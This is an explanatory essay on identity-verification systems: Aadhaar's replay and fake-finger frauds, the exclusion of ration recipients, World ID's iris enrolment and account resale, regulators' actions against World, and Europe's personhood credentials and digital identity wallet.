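On 15 February 2017 UIDAI complained to the Delhi police about three companies: Axis Bank, Suvidhaa Infoserve, which provided banking services on Axis Bank's behalf, and eMudhra, which issues digital signatures. UIDAI had noticed 397 biometric transactions by one person and accused the firms of illegally storing biometric data and replaying it. According to Scroll.in's *Aadhaar's governing body files complaint against three firms for illegal authentication*, 194 of the transactions went through Axis Bank, 112 through eMudhra and 91 through Suvidhaa. A later Scroll.in article dates the transactions from 14 July 2016 to 19 February 2017, although the second date is four days after the complaint.

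*Aadhaar Officials meet Axis Bank, Suvidhaa reps about misuse; services still suspended* (Sengupta, 2017) reports that UIDAI had found the same biometric match in concurrent transactions. Two scans of the same finger always differ slightly because the finger's angle and pressure vary, so the repeated match pointed to a stored scan. UIDAI suspended the firms' Aadhaar services while it investigated.

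The companies said that the incident happened in a testing environment. An Axis Bank spokesperson told reporters that a Suvidhaa developer carried out four live authentications while testing was still going on, according to Identity Week's *UIDAI says biometric database was not breached*. That account is hard to reconcile with 397 transactions over seven months, unless the two figures count different things.

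UIDAI's *Press Statement 05.03.2017* (2017) was milder in tone than its complaint. It described an isolated case in which an employee of the bank's agent company had tried to misuse his own biometrics, and stressed that nobody had breached UIDAI's database. Both points may be true, but they aren't very reassuring. Software that can resend an employee's scan can also resend a customer's, and an attacker can copy a scan on its way to the central database without breaching it.

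### Signing each scan

UIDAI's remedy was to move the cryptography into the reader. Under its specification, each "registered device" has its own private key and signs every scan before any other software receives it. Let *F* be the fingerprint record, *t* the time of the scan and *d* the device's unique code. The device first computes *H*(*F*), a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. It then signs

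*H*(*F*) + *t* + *d*

where + means writing the parts one after another. Finally, the manufacturer's certified software encrypts the result and hands it to the bank's or shop's application, which can forward it but can't read it. Some cameras now sign photographs at the moment of capture on the same principle.

If Mallory intercepts this package and sends it again next week, the time inside it will be a week old. If he changes the time, the signature will no longer match. The time therefore prevents replay as a nonce would, provided that the server rejects old and repeated packages. Unlike a nonce, the time comes from the device rather than the verifier, so the system has to trust the device's clock. The specification calls for the more secure readers to synchronise their clocks at least once a day and not to trust the time on the attached computer.

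Mallory might also try to get a fresh signature by feeding an old fingerprint into a genuine reader. The specification requires manufacturers to prevent this and to prevent anyone from extracting the private key. How well they can do so depends on where the signing happens. With a Level 0 device, it happens in software on an ordinary phone or computer, and with a Level 1 device, in a protected area of the hardware that the operating system can't reach.

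UIDAI began instructing the firms that use Aadhaar about the new readers in January 2017, a month before its complaint. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *From 1 March, only registered devices to be used to authenticate Aadhaar*, UIDAI set a deadline of 1 June 2017 and then extended it six times. The old readers therefore remained in use until March 2018, more than a year after UIDAI had reported a replay to the police. Level 1 fingerprint readers followed in 2022, and in January 2023 UIDAI wrote to the industry about phasing out Level 0 devices.

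The signature shows which device made a scan and when, but not what the scan was for. It doesn't cover the payment amount, so Alice has to trust the agent about what she is authorising.

### Fingerprints from property records

A registered device also signs the scan of whatever touches its sensor, so a rubber copy of Alice's finger produces a new scan with the correct time and a valid signature. This is a presentation attack, and the signature does not prevent it.

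In July 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that the central bank had traced most fraud in the payment system to Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints taken from outside it, mainly from land and property registration records. Biometric Update's *Indian PM warned of rising Aadhaar payment fraud* explains that state websites had posted sale deeds containing the parties' biometric data.

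Fraudsters have copied staff fingerprints too. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Illegal Use of Aadhaar Biometrics* (2022) mentions attempts to enter the authentication system with a "gummy finger" of an authorised operator. An operator could also rent out his fingerprint by supplying the mould himself, and a registered device couldn't detect that either.

UIDAI responded with liveness checks. Older fingerprint matching relied on minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Since 28 February 2023, UIDAI has also used machine learning to judge from an image of the whole print whether it came from a living finger, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication*. UIDAI's *Biometric Devices* says that newer readers now reject artificial fingers before a scan leaves the device.

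Official figures don't show how well this works. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024) says that citizens had reported around 29,000 incidents of fraud in the Aadhaar payment system by July 2024, but that the national crime bureau keeps no separate figure for cloned biometrics.

Reports from banks show a sharp rise since then. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) lists 366 Aadhaar-related frauds in the financial year that ended in March 2025 and 3,319 in the next. Part of the increase is because banks began to report these frauds as a separate category only in November 2024, according to Kashmir Life's *India's Cyber Fraud Loss Crosses Rs 3,500 Cr in Five Years*, so the first figure probably covers about five months. Even so, a full year at that rate would have brought fewer than 900.

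The 3,319 frauds involved 21.9 million rupees, or about a quarter of a million US dollars. The number of frauds is tiny compared with more than a billion withdrawals a year, but it is surely too low, because since July 2024 banks have reported only the cases they conclude were frauds against the bank. This may leave out many customers who were tricked.

Other defences reduce the damage without checking whether a finger is real. The payment system's operator limits withdrawals to 50,000 rupees a month and lets customers switch Aadhaar payments off. UIDAI lets people lock their biometrics so that nobody can use them, but the electronics ministry lists this lock among the common reasons genuine people fail the check. Biometric Update reports that large banks added safeguards such as linking accounts to mobile phones, and that 10% to 15% of transactions then failed. An unnamed banker said many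 of these customers have no phone.

### Turned away from the ration shop

Failures of this kind matter more in a ration shop, because the person refused may have no other affordable source of food. In December 2017, 94,030 ration cards in Andhra Pradesh failed Aadhaar authentication, according to the Indian School of Business' *Aadhaar authentication failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*. The two worst districts had failure rates just above 5%. In 92% of the failures, the scan didn't match the stored record.

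Some of these failures may have been correct refusals of impostors, which the figures don't distinguish from refusals of genuine customers with worn fingers. Only 5,264 of the cards had also failed in November, so most households weren't permanently locked out, but a household refused in December still went short that month even if it got through in January.

*Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) found a lower rate in the capital, where 1.3% of active cards, or 19,482, failed in March 2018. Fingerprint checks failed 0.5% of the time and iris checks 2%, but one-time codes sent to a phone failed 18% of the time. Many of the people who used the codes may have already failed the other checks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the codes are still a poor fallback.

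Ration refusals became a national issue in October 2017, when newspapers reported the death of an 11-year-old girl in the eastern state of Jharkhand, who had allegedly starved in late September after a ration shop turned her family away. Deccan Herald reported that the food ministry then told states not to refuse rations to people who had no Aadhaar number or hadn't linked it to their ration card.

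### The Jharkhand trial

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured what the check achieved, also in Jharkhand, by combining a large randomised experiment with a natural one. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who faces a new rule first, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the rule. In a natural experiment, researchers study a change that they didn't assign by chance, so something else may have caused the difference.

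Compulsory biometric authentication did not by itself reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government pays for but that never reaches the people entitled to it. It also made life harder for the people who depended on the grain. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) summarise this result in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* as "pain without gain", and they had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study.

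A likely reason is that a fingerprint check stops only one kind of theft, in which a shopkeeper records a sale to a customer who never came. He can still scan Alice's finger, record 25 kilograms and hand her 20, because a genuine scan shows only that she was present, not how much she received.

The state then added reconciliation, which means using the machines' sales records to work out how much grain a shop should still have and sending it that much less. Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks and records sales of 80. The state assumes that 20 remain and sends 80 the next month. If the shopkeeper has already sold those 20 sacks illegally, he is now short, and he can either buy replacement grain or give his customers less.

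Muralidharan and colleagues found that leakage fell once reconciliation began, but beneficiaries also suffered more. They conclude that corruption fell over the reforms as a whole, while between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. That count covers all the reforms, so it isn't the number of people whose fingerprints failed to match.

Drèze and colleagues object that summaries of the study wrongly implied experimental proof that the fingerprint check had reduced leakage. In their reply, Muralidharan and colleagues defend their method and say their critics accept most of their findings. Both sides agree about the randomised part, which is the strongest evidence and shows no savings from the check alone. The evidence on reconciliation is weaker, though the effect is plausible because a shop that receives less grain has less to divert.

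A fall in leakage also doesn't settle whether the reforms were worth it. Alice can usually go elsewhere if a website wrongly refuses her, but if the ration shop does, the state keeps grain she was entitled to, and this can look like a saving in the accounts. Drawing on more than a decade of research, Muralidharan and colleagues advise governments to build in fallbacks that work offline, and to use Aadhaar to improve service before trying to save money with it.

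### What the Supreme Court decided

India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one on 26 September 2018 but limited its use (Doshi, 2018, *India Supreme Court Rules Aadhar Constitutional, but Sets Limits*). The government may require Aadhaar for filing tax returns and for subsidies, benefits and services that it pays for from its central fund. Schools may not require it for admission, and nobody has to link it to a bank account or mobile phone (National Herald, *Supreme Court upholds Aadhaar but strikes down certain sections*).

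The judges struck down the section of the Aadhaar Act that let private companies use the number to verify people. The Hindu's *Highlights of the Aadhaar verdict* (2018) notes that they also struck down a power to share data with officials in the interest of national security. They struck down a rule that let only UIDAI file a criminal complaint about a data breach, too. UIDAI may keep authentication records for no more than six months. Those records are sensitive even without the fingerprints because they show where and when people proved who they were. Parliament amended the law in 2019 to let people choose to identify themselves to banks with Aadhaar.

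The majority sided with the government on the issue of people whom the system wrongly refuses. Justice A. K. Sikri said that the exclusion of a few couldn't justify denying the benefits to the many, according to Firstpost's *Aadhaar verdict live updates* (2018). The court also reasoned that the Act doesn't itself cause exclusion, because a person who fails authentication can prove their identity by other means, but this argument depends on how well those other means work.

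### The fallback on paper

The government has consistently said that nobody may lose a benefit because a scan fails. The electronics ministry's *Aadhaar Related Technical Glitches* (2020) lists fallbacks. Offices should provide iris scanners alongside fingerprint readers where feasible. If the network is down, they can use coupons with QR codes or one-time codes. If no online check is possible, staff should accept the Aadhaar card and record the transaction in a register, which should be audited from time to time.

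These instructions go back to circulars from late 2017. In December 2018, three months after the judgment, a member of parliament asked how many people had used the fallbacks, and whether the government had acted against officials who refused people anyway. The ministry's *Denial of Entitlement to Beneficiaries on Aadhaar Authentication* (2018) gave no figures for either. The minister replied that UIDAI's circular was only "of an advisory nature", and that ministries had been asked to pass it on to the states. In 2025 another member asked whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine people had lost benefits, and the ministry's answer mentioned no survey.

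An honest shopkeeper may also avoid the register, because each handwritten entry risks trouble with an auditor. Dishonest shopkeepers can use it to record sales that never happened, which the fingerprint check was meant to prevent. Officials who want to stop this fraud have a reason to make the register difficult to use, which hurts the people with worn fingers who need it.

### Face checks and new requirements

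UIDAI now promotes face and iris checks to people whose fingerprints have worn away through age or manual work. The ministry said in 2025 that face checks are especially useful for older people and labourers. They should help many of them, since manual work doesn't wear away a face. But photographs of faces are far easier to find than fingerprints, so a face check depends even more on its liveness test. A stricter test stops more copies but also refuses more genuine people. UIDAI's specification allows a phone to serve as a registered device, in which case it would also sign its captures.

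In March 2025 the food ministry extended the checks, giving states until the end of April to verify every ration-card holder biometrically. According to India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion*, the ministry warned that states might otherwise lose subsidies and part of their grain. This gives states a strong reason to remove people who haven't passed the check, despite the rule against refusing them.

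Since 1 October 2026, households have also needed an Aadhaar biometric check to get subsidised cooking gas refills. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary the number still is. The 2018 judgment appears to allow the requirement, because the refills are publicly subsidised. A household that can't pass the check, and whose supplier offers no alternative, would have to pay the full price.

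## World ID: iris enrolment, resold accounts and regulators

Like Aadhaar, World ID depends on comparing every newcomer with everyone already enrolled. But a private company runs it, and the credential shows a website that its holder is a unique human without revealing who they are. Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, founded the company, Tools for Humanity, in 2019 with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. They launched the project, now called World, as Worldcoin in 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *World (blockchain)*. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that about 18 million people had enrolled by April 2026 and had used their credentials 150 million times. The company aims to enrol a billion people.

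### What happens at the Orb

Alice installs an app, which creates a private key and a public key on her phone. She then visits an Orb, a sphere with cameras inside, and looks into it while showing it a QR code from the app. The code contains her public key, so the Orb can approve that key. Vitalik Buterin (2023) describes this procedure in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*. He co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain that World builds on.

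The Orb first checks whether Alice is a living person. It photographs her under several kinds of light, and software inside the device looks for signs of a copy. WorldDAO's *World ID*, a chapter of World's white paper, acknowledges that no biometric system can resist every presentation attack and aims instead to make each attack expensive.

Then the system has to decide whether Alice has enrolled before. The Orb turns the pattern of her iris into an iris code, a string of 12,800 bits, and adds a mask that marks the unreliable ones, such as those hidden by an eyelid. The system compares the new code with each stored one:

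distance = bits that differ ÷ bits that are reliable in both scans

Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so the system looks for a small distance between codes. Alice may also have tilted her head, so it compares each pair of codes at 31 slightly different rotations, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a paper on the system. Checking one new code against 18 million stored codes therefore takes about 558 million comparisons.

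World uses irises instead of faces because it has to compare each newcomer with millions of people. NIST's rules for remote identity checks allow a face to match the wrong person once in 10,000 comparisons. At that rate, a newcomer would wrongly match about 1,800 of 18 million people. Good face software does better than the rule requires, but an error rate low enough for comparing two pictures can still be too high for comparing one picture with millions.

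If one person enrols twice at almost the same moment, both searches may correctly find no earlier record, but those results can be out of date by the time they are used. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) reproduced this failure on a model of another system. The World documents they inspected don't establish whether World prevents it.

If Alice passes both checks, the Orb signs an approval and her public key is added to a public list. The Orb then encrypts her pictures, sends them to her phone and deletes its own copies, according to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

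### What a website receives

When a website asks Alice to prove that she is human, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list. The website doesn't learn which one. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, each proof usually applies to one particular action, such as casting a vote.

The proof comes with a nullifier, a code that here depends on the user, the website and the action. If Alice buys a concert ticket and then tries to buy another under the same one-per-person rule, the ticket site receives the same code and refuses the second purchase.

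This also defeats an ordinary replay attack, as long as the site records the codes it receives. If Mallory copies Alice's proof and sends it to the ticket site again, it arrives with a code that the site has already recorded. Nethermind's developer guide, *Nullifier Tracking*, warns that apps that don't keep track of nullifiers are open to replay. Sending the proof to a different site won't work either, because each proof is for one action.

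Mallory might instead intercept the proof and submit it before Alice does. To prevent this, a site can have Alice's phone include a signal in the proof, such as the name of the account that should get the ticket. If Mallory changes the name, the proof becomes invalid. The developer notes in World's *walletkit-core* list replay among the attacks a signal can prevent.

### What version 4.0 changed

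Until 2026 a World ID was tied to the phone that Alice had with her at the Orb. Version 4.0, which World presented on 17 April 2026, replaced the single key with an account that can hold several keys, so she can use a phone and a tablet. If her phone is stolen, she can cancel its key and add a new one, as Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains. She can also choose a recovery agent to help if she loses her keys, according to Coinlive.

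The nullifiers changed too. A group of servers now helps produce each one without seeing Alice's input. Because the servers' secret goes into the result, nobody can compute her nullifiers alone. Each nullifier can also be used only once, so a website cannot turn it into a permanent label for her.

Single-use codes are awkward for a site that Alice visits every day, so version 4.0 adds sessions. She proves once that she is unique, and later proofs show that the same account has returned. World's developer documentation compares the code in a session proof to a nonce and warns that the code does not guarantee uniqueness. A site that relied on session proofs alone could therefore let Alice open many accounts.

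The site also has to choose the scope of each code carefully. IPTF, whose guidance for developers appears on Ethereum's website, warns that a scope that is too broad lets services link a person's activity, while one that is too narrow doesn't stop repeated use. If a forum asked for a new code every day and allowed one registration per code, Alice could open 365 accounts a year.

Another addition is a public register of the websites that may request proofs. Alice's app can check it to see where a request really comes from, which helps against the relay attack in which Mallory's game passes Alice a ticket site's challenge.

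Version 4.0 also has three levels of proof: a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan. Each website chooses which it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. World rates the selfie lowest. Only the Orb scan includes the iris comparison, so "verified with World ID" doesn't always mean that someone is unique.

### Accounts that change hands

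The cryptography shows that someone is using a key that an Orb approved, but it can't show that they are the person whose eyes the Orb scanned.

In 2023 the Chinese news outlet BlockBeats reported that people in mainland China, where World had no Orbs, were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World replied that people had passed the check at an Orb and the resulting World IDs had gone to someone else's app, but that nobody was trading scans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data* quotes the company's figure of "a few hundred instances", at a time when World had about 1.7 million sign-ups.

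World's explanation is plausible, because paying a volunteer to enrol avoids having to fool the Orb with a copied iris. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* also points out that BlockBeats had not established whether the scans on sale were genuine or had been used to register. The count is less reliable, because it covers only the cases that World detected, and a sale is hard to detect when a willing person enrols with their own eyes.

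World responded by replacing its fixed QR codes with changing ones. A changing code works like a nonce, so a saved picture of a buyer's code soon becomes useless. A buyer and a seller can still cooperate while the code is valid.

Two years later, Surapong Plengkham, the secretary-general of Thailand's data protection regulator, said investigators had found a scheme that paid people in coins to have their eyes scanned, for use by "other individuals". Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* translates his words from a Thai news agency. He did not say how large the scheme was, and the translation does not make clear whether the other individuals received the accounts or only the coins.

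The blockchain investigator ZachXBT has since argued that the black market undermines the project's original purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many World IDs have changed hands.

### A thousand accounts need a thousand people

World's main answer is that buying accounts is slow and expensive compared with running bots. In a February 2026 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania* (2026), Blania acknowledged that someone could hire a room full of verified people to post AI-written text, but said the number of people would limit the damage. He contrasted this with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one developer had apparently registered 500,000 accounts. In the podcast *How World ID Is Redefining Internet Identity*, World's staff similarly argue that a person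 with 1,000 phones can fool Apple's Face ID, because it doesn't check whether the same face has unlocked another phone, but can't fool World ID.

The argument is good for very large numbers of accounts. At the 2023 price of $30 each, half a million accounts would cost $15 million, and the buyer would have to get half a million people to an Orb. A World ID costs about 30,000 times as much as a solved CAPTCHA, which costs about a tenth of a cent.

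A thousand accounts would cost only $30,000, though, and finding a thousand willing people is not especially hard. One Idena operator had about 1,400 accounts. A thousand accounts could decide a small online election but would make little difference on a social network with a billion users.

A buyer can use one World ID to open an account on every site that accepts the credential, so the cost per account falls as more sites join. Nullifiers make this harder to notice because they prevent sites from comparing their visitors. This protects Alice from being tracked, but it also prevents the sites from discovering that the same thousand credentials keep turning up.

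### Checking the face again

World began piloting Face Auth in 2024. According to Fadilpašić in *Worldcoin Introduces the Pilot of Its Face Auth Technology*, the aim is that only the person who visited the Orb can use the account. Alice takes a selfie, and her phone compares it with the face picture that the Orb signed and sent to her. Zoom's Deep Face badge uses the same signed picture.

If every site required this check, a buyer of Alice's account would have to get her to look into a camera each time he used it. A thousand accounts would require a thousand people on call. He would in effect be renting the account, which Ohlhaver and colleagues expected to happen if a scheme stopped resale. Renting costs more, but the face check can't detect it because Alice's face is genuine.

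Face Auth also runs on a phone that its owner controls. World acknowledges in its white paper that the phone might not be running the right software and that the camera's input might be false, so it recommends using the check only when little is at stake. For more important decisions, Alice could return to an Orb and have her irises checked again. World compares this to visiting a bank or a notary, a trip that is reasonable before a large transfer but not before posting a comment.

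The check reduces privacy even when everything stays on the phone. Someone who joined to prove they are human without being identified has to keep a picture of their face for as long as they want to use the check.

A draft of a newer design would move the comparison to a secure enclave in the cloud, a protected part of a server that even its operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The phone's owner could then no longer tamper with the comparison, but the enclave would receive the raw images, as Wang and colleagues note. Companies that scan faces for age checks must also choose between trusting the user's device and collecting the user's picture.

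Wang and colleagues instead propose having a certified device take and sign the picture. Alice's phone would then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the picture matches her enrolment, which took their prototype about two seconds. Neither a cloud server nor the website would see her face, but she would need certified hardware, which most people don't have.

### Buterin's objections

Buterin grouped his concerns in 2023 under privacy, accessibility, centralisation and security. World has dealt with some of them better than others.

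Buterin worried that anyone who scanned a person's eyes could check the database to learn whether that person had joined. The iris codes might also reveal sex, ethnicity or perhaps a medical condition. He thought the leak was small enough to accept, but suggested that those who disagreed could use multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data.

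World adopted multi-party computation to compare iris codes. In a simple version, a system hides the number 7 by giving one server a random number, such as 23, and another server −16. Neither server can work out the 7 alone, but they can do arithmetic on their fragments and combine only the final answer. World's method is more elaborate, and according to Wang and colleagues, its security assumes that the servers follow the protocol and that most of them don't pool their fragments. This is a clear improvement on one central database, but Alice still has to trust the organisations that run the servers.

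When only a few hundred Orbs existed, Buterin doubted that there would ever be one within five kilometres of everyone. World now sends Orbs to groups on request and plans to place enough in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles for most residents to be within 5 to 10 minutes of one. That does little for someone in a small town. Far more people can use the selfie and document options, but these give weaker proof.

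Centralisation is the objection World has answered least. Outsiders can't be sure that an Orb contains only what its designs show. A dishonest manufacturer could issue credentials for any number of people who don't exist, and every later cryptographic check would accept them. World's white paper says the World foundation can cancel the credentials a bad Orb issued, and that the people affected can enrol again at another Orb. This limits the damage once somebody notices. In 2023 the company said other manufacturers would eventually build Orbs. In June 2026, a quote in Fortune (2026) still described decentralisation as something that "has to" happen.

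Buterin was not very worried about 3D-printed eyes. The teams behind World and a rival scheme had told him that serious fakes were rare because hiring real people was so cheap. Many of those people had never heard of proof of personhood and would gladly hold up a stranger's QR code for $30.

His remedy for resale was to let people enrol again and cancel the old credential. A seller could then take back the account after the sale, so fewer buyers would risk paying for one. World planned such a procedure, but the white paper notes that a person who gets a new credential also gets new nullifiers, and could use them to vote or claim a reward twice. For votes, the white paper suggests excluding anyone who has recovered their credential since voting began.

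In version 4.0 the codes depend on the account instead of a single key, so replacing a key should no longer reset them. But the recovery agent is optional, and World describes it as a remedy for lost keys. The agent will probably do more to help people who lose their phones than to deter people from selling their accounts.

Buterin acknowledged that enrolling again doesn't stop people from renting out their accounts. It also does little against a government, which could force people to enrol with keys it holds and then ban independent Orbs. World's white paper also says that the project's measures can't fully prevent collusion, such as paying others to vote a certain way. Buterin still thought proof of personhood was worth pursuing, because he expected state identity systems, money and small closed communities to take its place otherwise.

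### What the regulators objected to

Buterin saw one advantage in paying people a coin for enrolling, because it would teach them what a World ID was worth and give those who had sold theirs a reason to return to an Orb. But many regulators objected to the payment. When the project launched, the American privacy group EPIC (2023) accused it of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" to give up biometric data they can never change.

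In November 2025, Thailand's regulator also found that collecting iris scans in exchange for cryptocurrency broke the country's Personal Data Protection Act, and it ordered Tools for Humanity to delete 1.2 million scans (Smalley, 2025, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*). The Thai operation stopped scanning but said it would challenge the decision in court.

A criminal inquiry followed. In January 2026, the Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) reported that most participants had come for the coins and either misunderstood the consent they were giving or didn't know it was necessary. The investigators also reported irregularities in how the project handed out coins from abroad, which they were treating as a possible offence under the Computer Crimes Act. They were still looking for other offences, including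 any by officials, because the companies behind the project had links to an agreement between the digital ministry and a foreign fund.

Other authorities have acted on related grounds:

| Place | Main action | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Temporary ban on collecting data, March 2024 | Poor information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong | Order to stop scanning, May 2024 | Collecting more than necessary and keeping it too long |
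| Germany (Bavaria) | Order to let people have their data deleted, December 2024 | Right to deletion, and no valid legal basis for some earlier data |
| Brazil | Ban on paying for scans, January 2025 | Payment may stop consent from being free |
| Kenya | High Court order to delete the data, May 2025 | Consent obtained through payment, and no proper assessment of the privacy risks |
| Thailand | Ban and order to delete, November 2025 | Consent and payment |

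These decisions concern what people agreed to and what data the company kept, not whether somebody can fool the Orb. Only the Thai case also raised the question of who ended up with the accounts. A regulator's ban is therefore poor evidence that World ID fails to tell people apart, and accurate iris comparison does not resolve a complaint about consent. But the consent problem and the resale of accounts may share a cause, because someone who enrols only for the coins, without understanding that they have also received a World ID, has little reason to keep it.

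The German order conflicts with how the system works. To stop Alice from enrolling twice, World has to keep some record of her eyes. If it deletes everything at her request, she can enrol again as a new person unless it also cancels her old credential. World appealed and maintains that the divided codes no longer identify anyone and so aren't personal data. Thailand's order raises the same problem for 1.2 million people, about 7% of everyone enrolled at the time.

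Bans also weaken the defences against resale, because people in a country without Orbs can't use one to reclaim an account or have their irises checked again.

As of April 2026, World was still under a ban or other regulatory action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea, according to Biometric Update. Smalley also lists bans in the Philippines and Indonesia.

### The offer to banks

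In October 2026 World announced World ID for banking and finance, calling it its "first industry-specific push", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). Blania presented it at Money20/20, a financial technology conference in Las Vegas. The product combines three existing ones: the World ID app, the Zoom check, and AgentKit, which links an AI agent to a verified person. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), banks can use it with both staff and customers to keep deepfakes and fraudulent AI out of transactions and video calls.

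Unlike a social network, a bank already knows its customers' names and has seen their documents, so proof that a customer is a unique human adds little. The bank needs to know that the person asking for a transfer is the one who opened the account. A World ID session can show that the same credential is being used again, but after a sale, a different person is using it. Only the face check connects the credential to a body, and World's white paper recommends the phone version of that check for low-stakes uses, which don't include large bank transfers.

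A bank also couldn't require World ID from all its customers. Axios cites an estimate that about 1.1 million of the people enrolled are in North America, and a bank in Thailand couldn't lawfully send its customers to an Orb while the ban lasts. World ID may suit a bank's employees better, because there are fewer of them and the bank can install an Orb in the office. Those employees would find it as hard to refuse a scan as office workers whose employers adopt the Zoom badge.

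## Europe's identity wallet and anonymous tokens

World scans irises partly because a private company has no register of people to start from. States already have registers, and an issuer could build on the official check that anyone with a passport or identity card has passed. Alice would show her document once and receive a credential that proves to websites that she is a person without revealing her name.

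### One credential per person and issuer

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out what such a credential should do. The 32 researchers came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and a number of other organisations. They didn't recommend a particular system. An issuer could be a government or a private body, and it could rely on tax numbers, passports, biometrics or people's social connections. They set two requirements:

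- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer.
- Alice appears at each website under a different pseudonym, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if websites and issuers pool their records.

A site can then limit each holder to a set number of accounts, such as one or three, and keep out anyone it has banned. World's nullifiers also make this possible.

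Adler and colleagues deliberately applied the limit per issuer rather than worldwide. If people could get any number of credentials, Mallory could collect thousands. If only one body issued them, it alone could decide who counts as a person online. With several issuers, Alice has a choice but can still hold only a limited number of credentials. The drawback is that she may appear as four different people on a site that accepts four issuers, and the site would have to ban her four times.

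Adler and colleagues expect people to sell and lend credentials if they can. They warn of "authentication farms", where people prove they are human and then hand the account to a bot, much as CAPTCHA solvers do now. Their main remedy is to make credentials expire quickly or have holders prove themselves again at regular intervals, for example by showing they still have the passport behind the credential. A quick way to cancel a stolen credential would also make theft less worthwhile.

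These remedies work better against thieves than against willing sellers. A thief who has Alice's credential but not her passport loses access at the next renewal, but if Mallory is paying Alice, she will renew it for him. The limit on accounts per person still applies. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an AI agent run their dating profile to deceive people. The credential doesn't prevent that, but one profile reaches fewer victims than hundreds would. A ban may also deter some sellers, because the site will exclude Alice for what Mallory does under her pseudonym, but that matters to her only if she wants to use the site herself.

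*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives formal definitions of requirements like these and efficient ways to meet them. It also adds credentials that people issue to one another as evidence of reputation. As Douceur showed, colluding holders could vouch for each other, so a site couldn't count people by these credentials alone. The framework relies on trusted authorities to ensure uniqueness.

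### Interviews with 23 people

Few people have used a credential like this, so Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people about the idea in October 2024 for *Personhood Credentials*. Nearly all of them lived in the United States or Europe. They watched a short explanatory video, then discussed six uses: banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employers' background checks. Finally, they sketched their own designs.

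Participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profit organisations. They preferred to get a credential by showing a government document, except for social media and chatbots. For chatbots, they preferred to use a phone number, which Adler and colleagues consider too easy to obtain in bulk.

Some of their worries were about things the cryptography is supposed to prevent. One woman rejected a government credential for social media because she feared surveillance, although an issuer that met the second requirement couldn't see where she used it. Another, who had heard of World ID, said she would stay with email because she knew what the companies kept. People can't check a cryptographic guarantee for themselves, so it may not reassure them much.

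Several participants worried that people would sell or share their credentials, or that a relative who helped with the set-up would keep access. They suggested regular face or fingerprint scans, checks at random moments and blocks on unfamiliar locations. One proposed a video interview in which applicants show the whole room to prove nobody is controlling them. All of these would reveal more about the holder than the credential does.

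The sample was small and unusual, with 61% of participants aged 25 to 34 and 87% holding a degree, so the study is better evidence of the range of concerns than of how common each one is.

### A wallet from the state

The European Union is building something close to what Adler and colleagues described, although mainly for other purposes. A 2024 regulation requires each of the 27 member states to offer its residents at least one free digital identity wallet. The wallet is a phone app that holds signed versions of official documents, such as driving licences and education records. Its core is a set of personal details that the state issues and signs, and that must be unique to one person within that country. According to Porcelli, a European Commission discussion paper says that proving possession of these details would be enough to show that somebody is human, provided a rate limit prevents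 reuse.

Countries have until 24 December 2026 to deliver a wallet, and most will miss the deadline. By mid-September only three had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said practically no country would be ready in time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on the requirements for certifying wallets.

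### How the wallet resists replay

When a state puts Alice's details in her wallet, it signs them together with a public key whose private key stays in her phone. Each time she shows her details to a site, the phone signs the site's nonce, so Mallory cannot impersonate her with just a copy of her document.

The wallet also makes relays harder, because a site must identify itself with a certificate before it can ask the wallet for anything. From 24 December, organisations will have to register to get this certificate. A game run by Mallory therefore couldn't easily pose as a ticket site.

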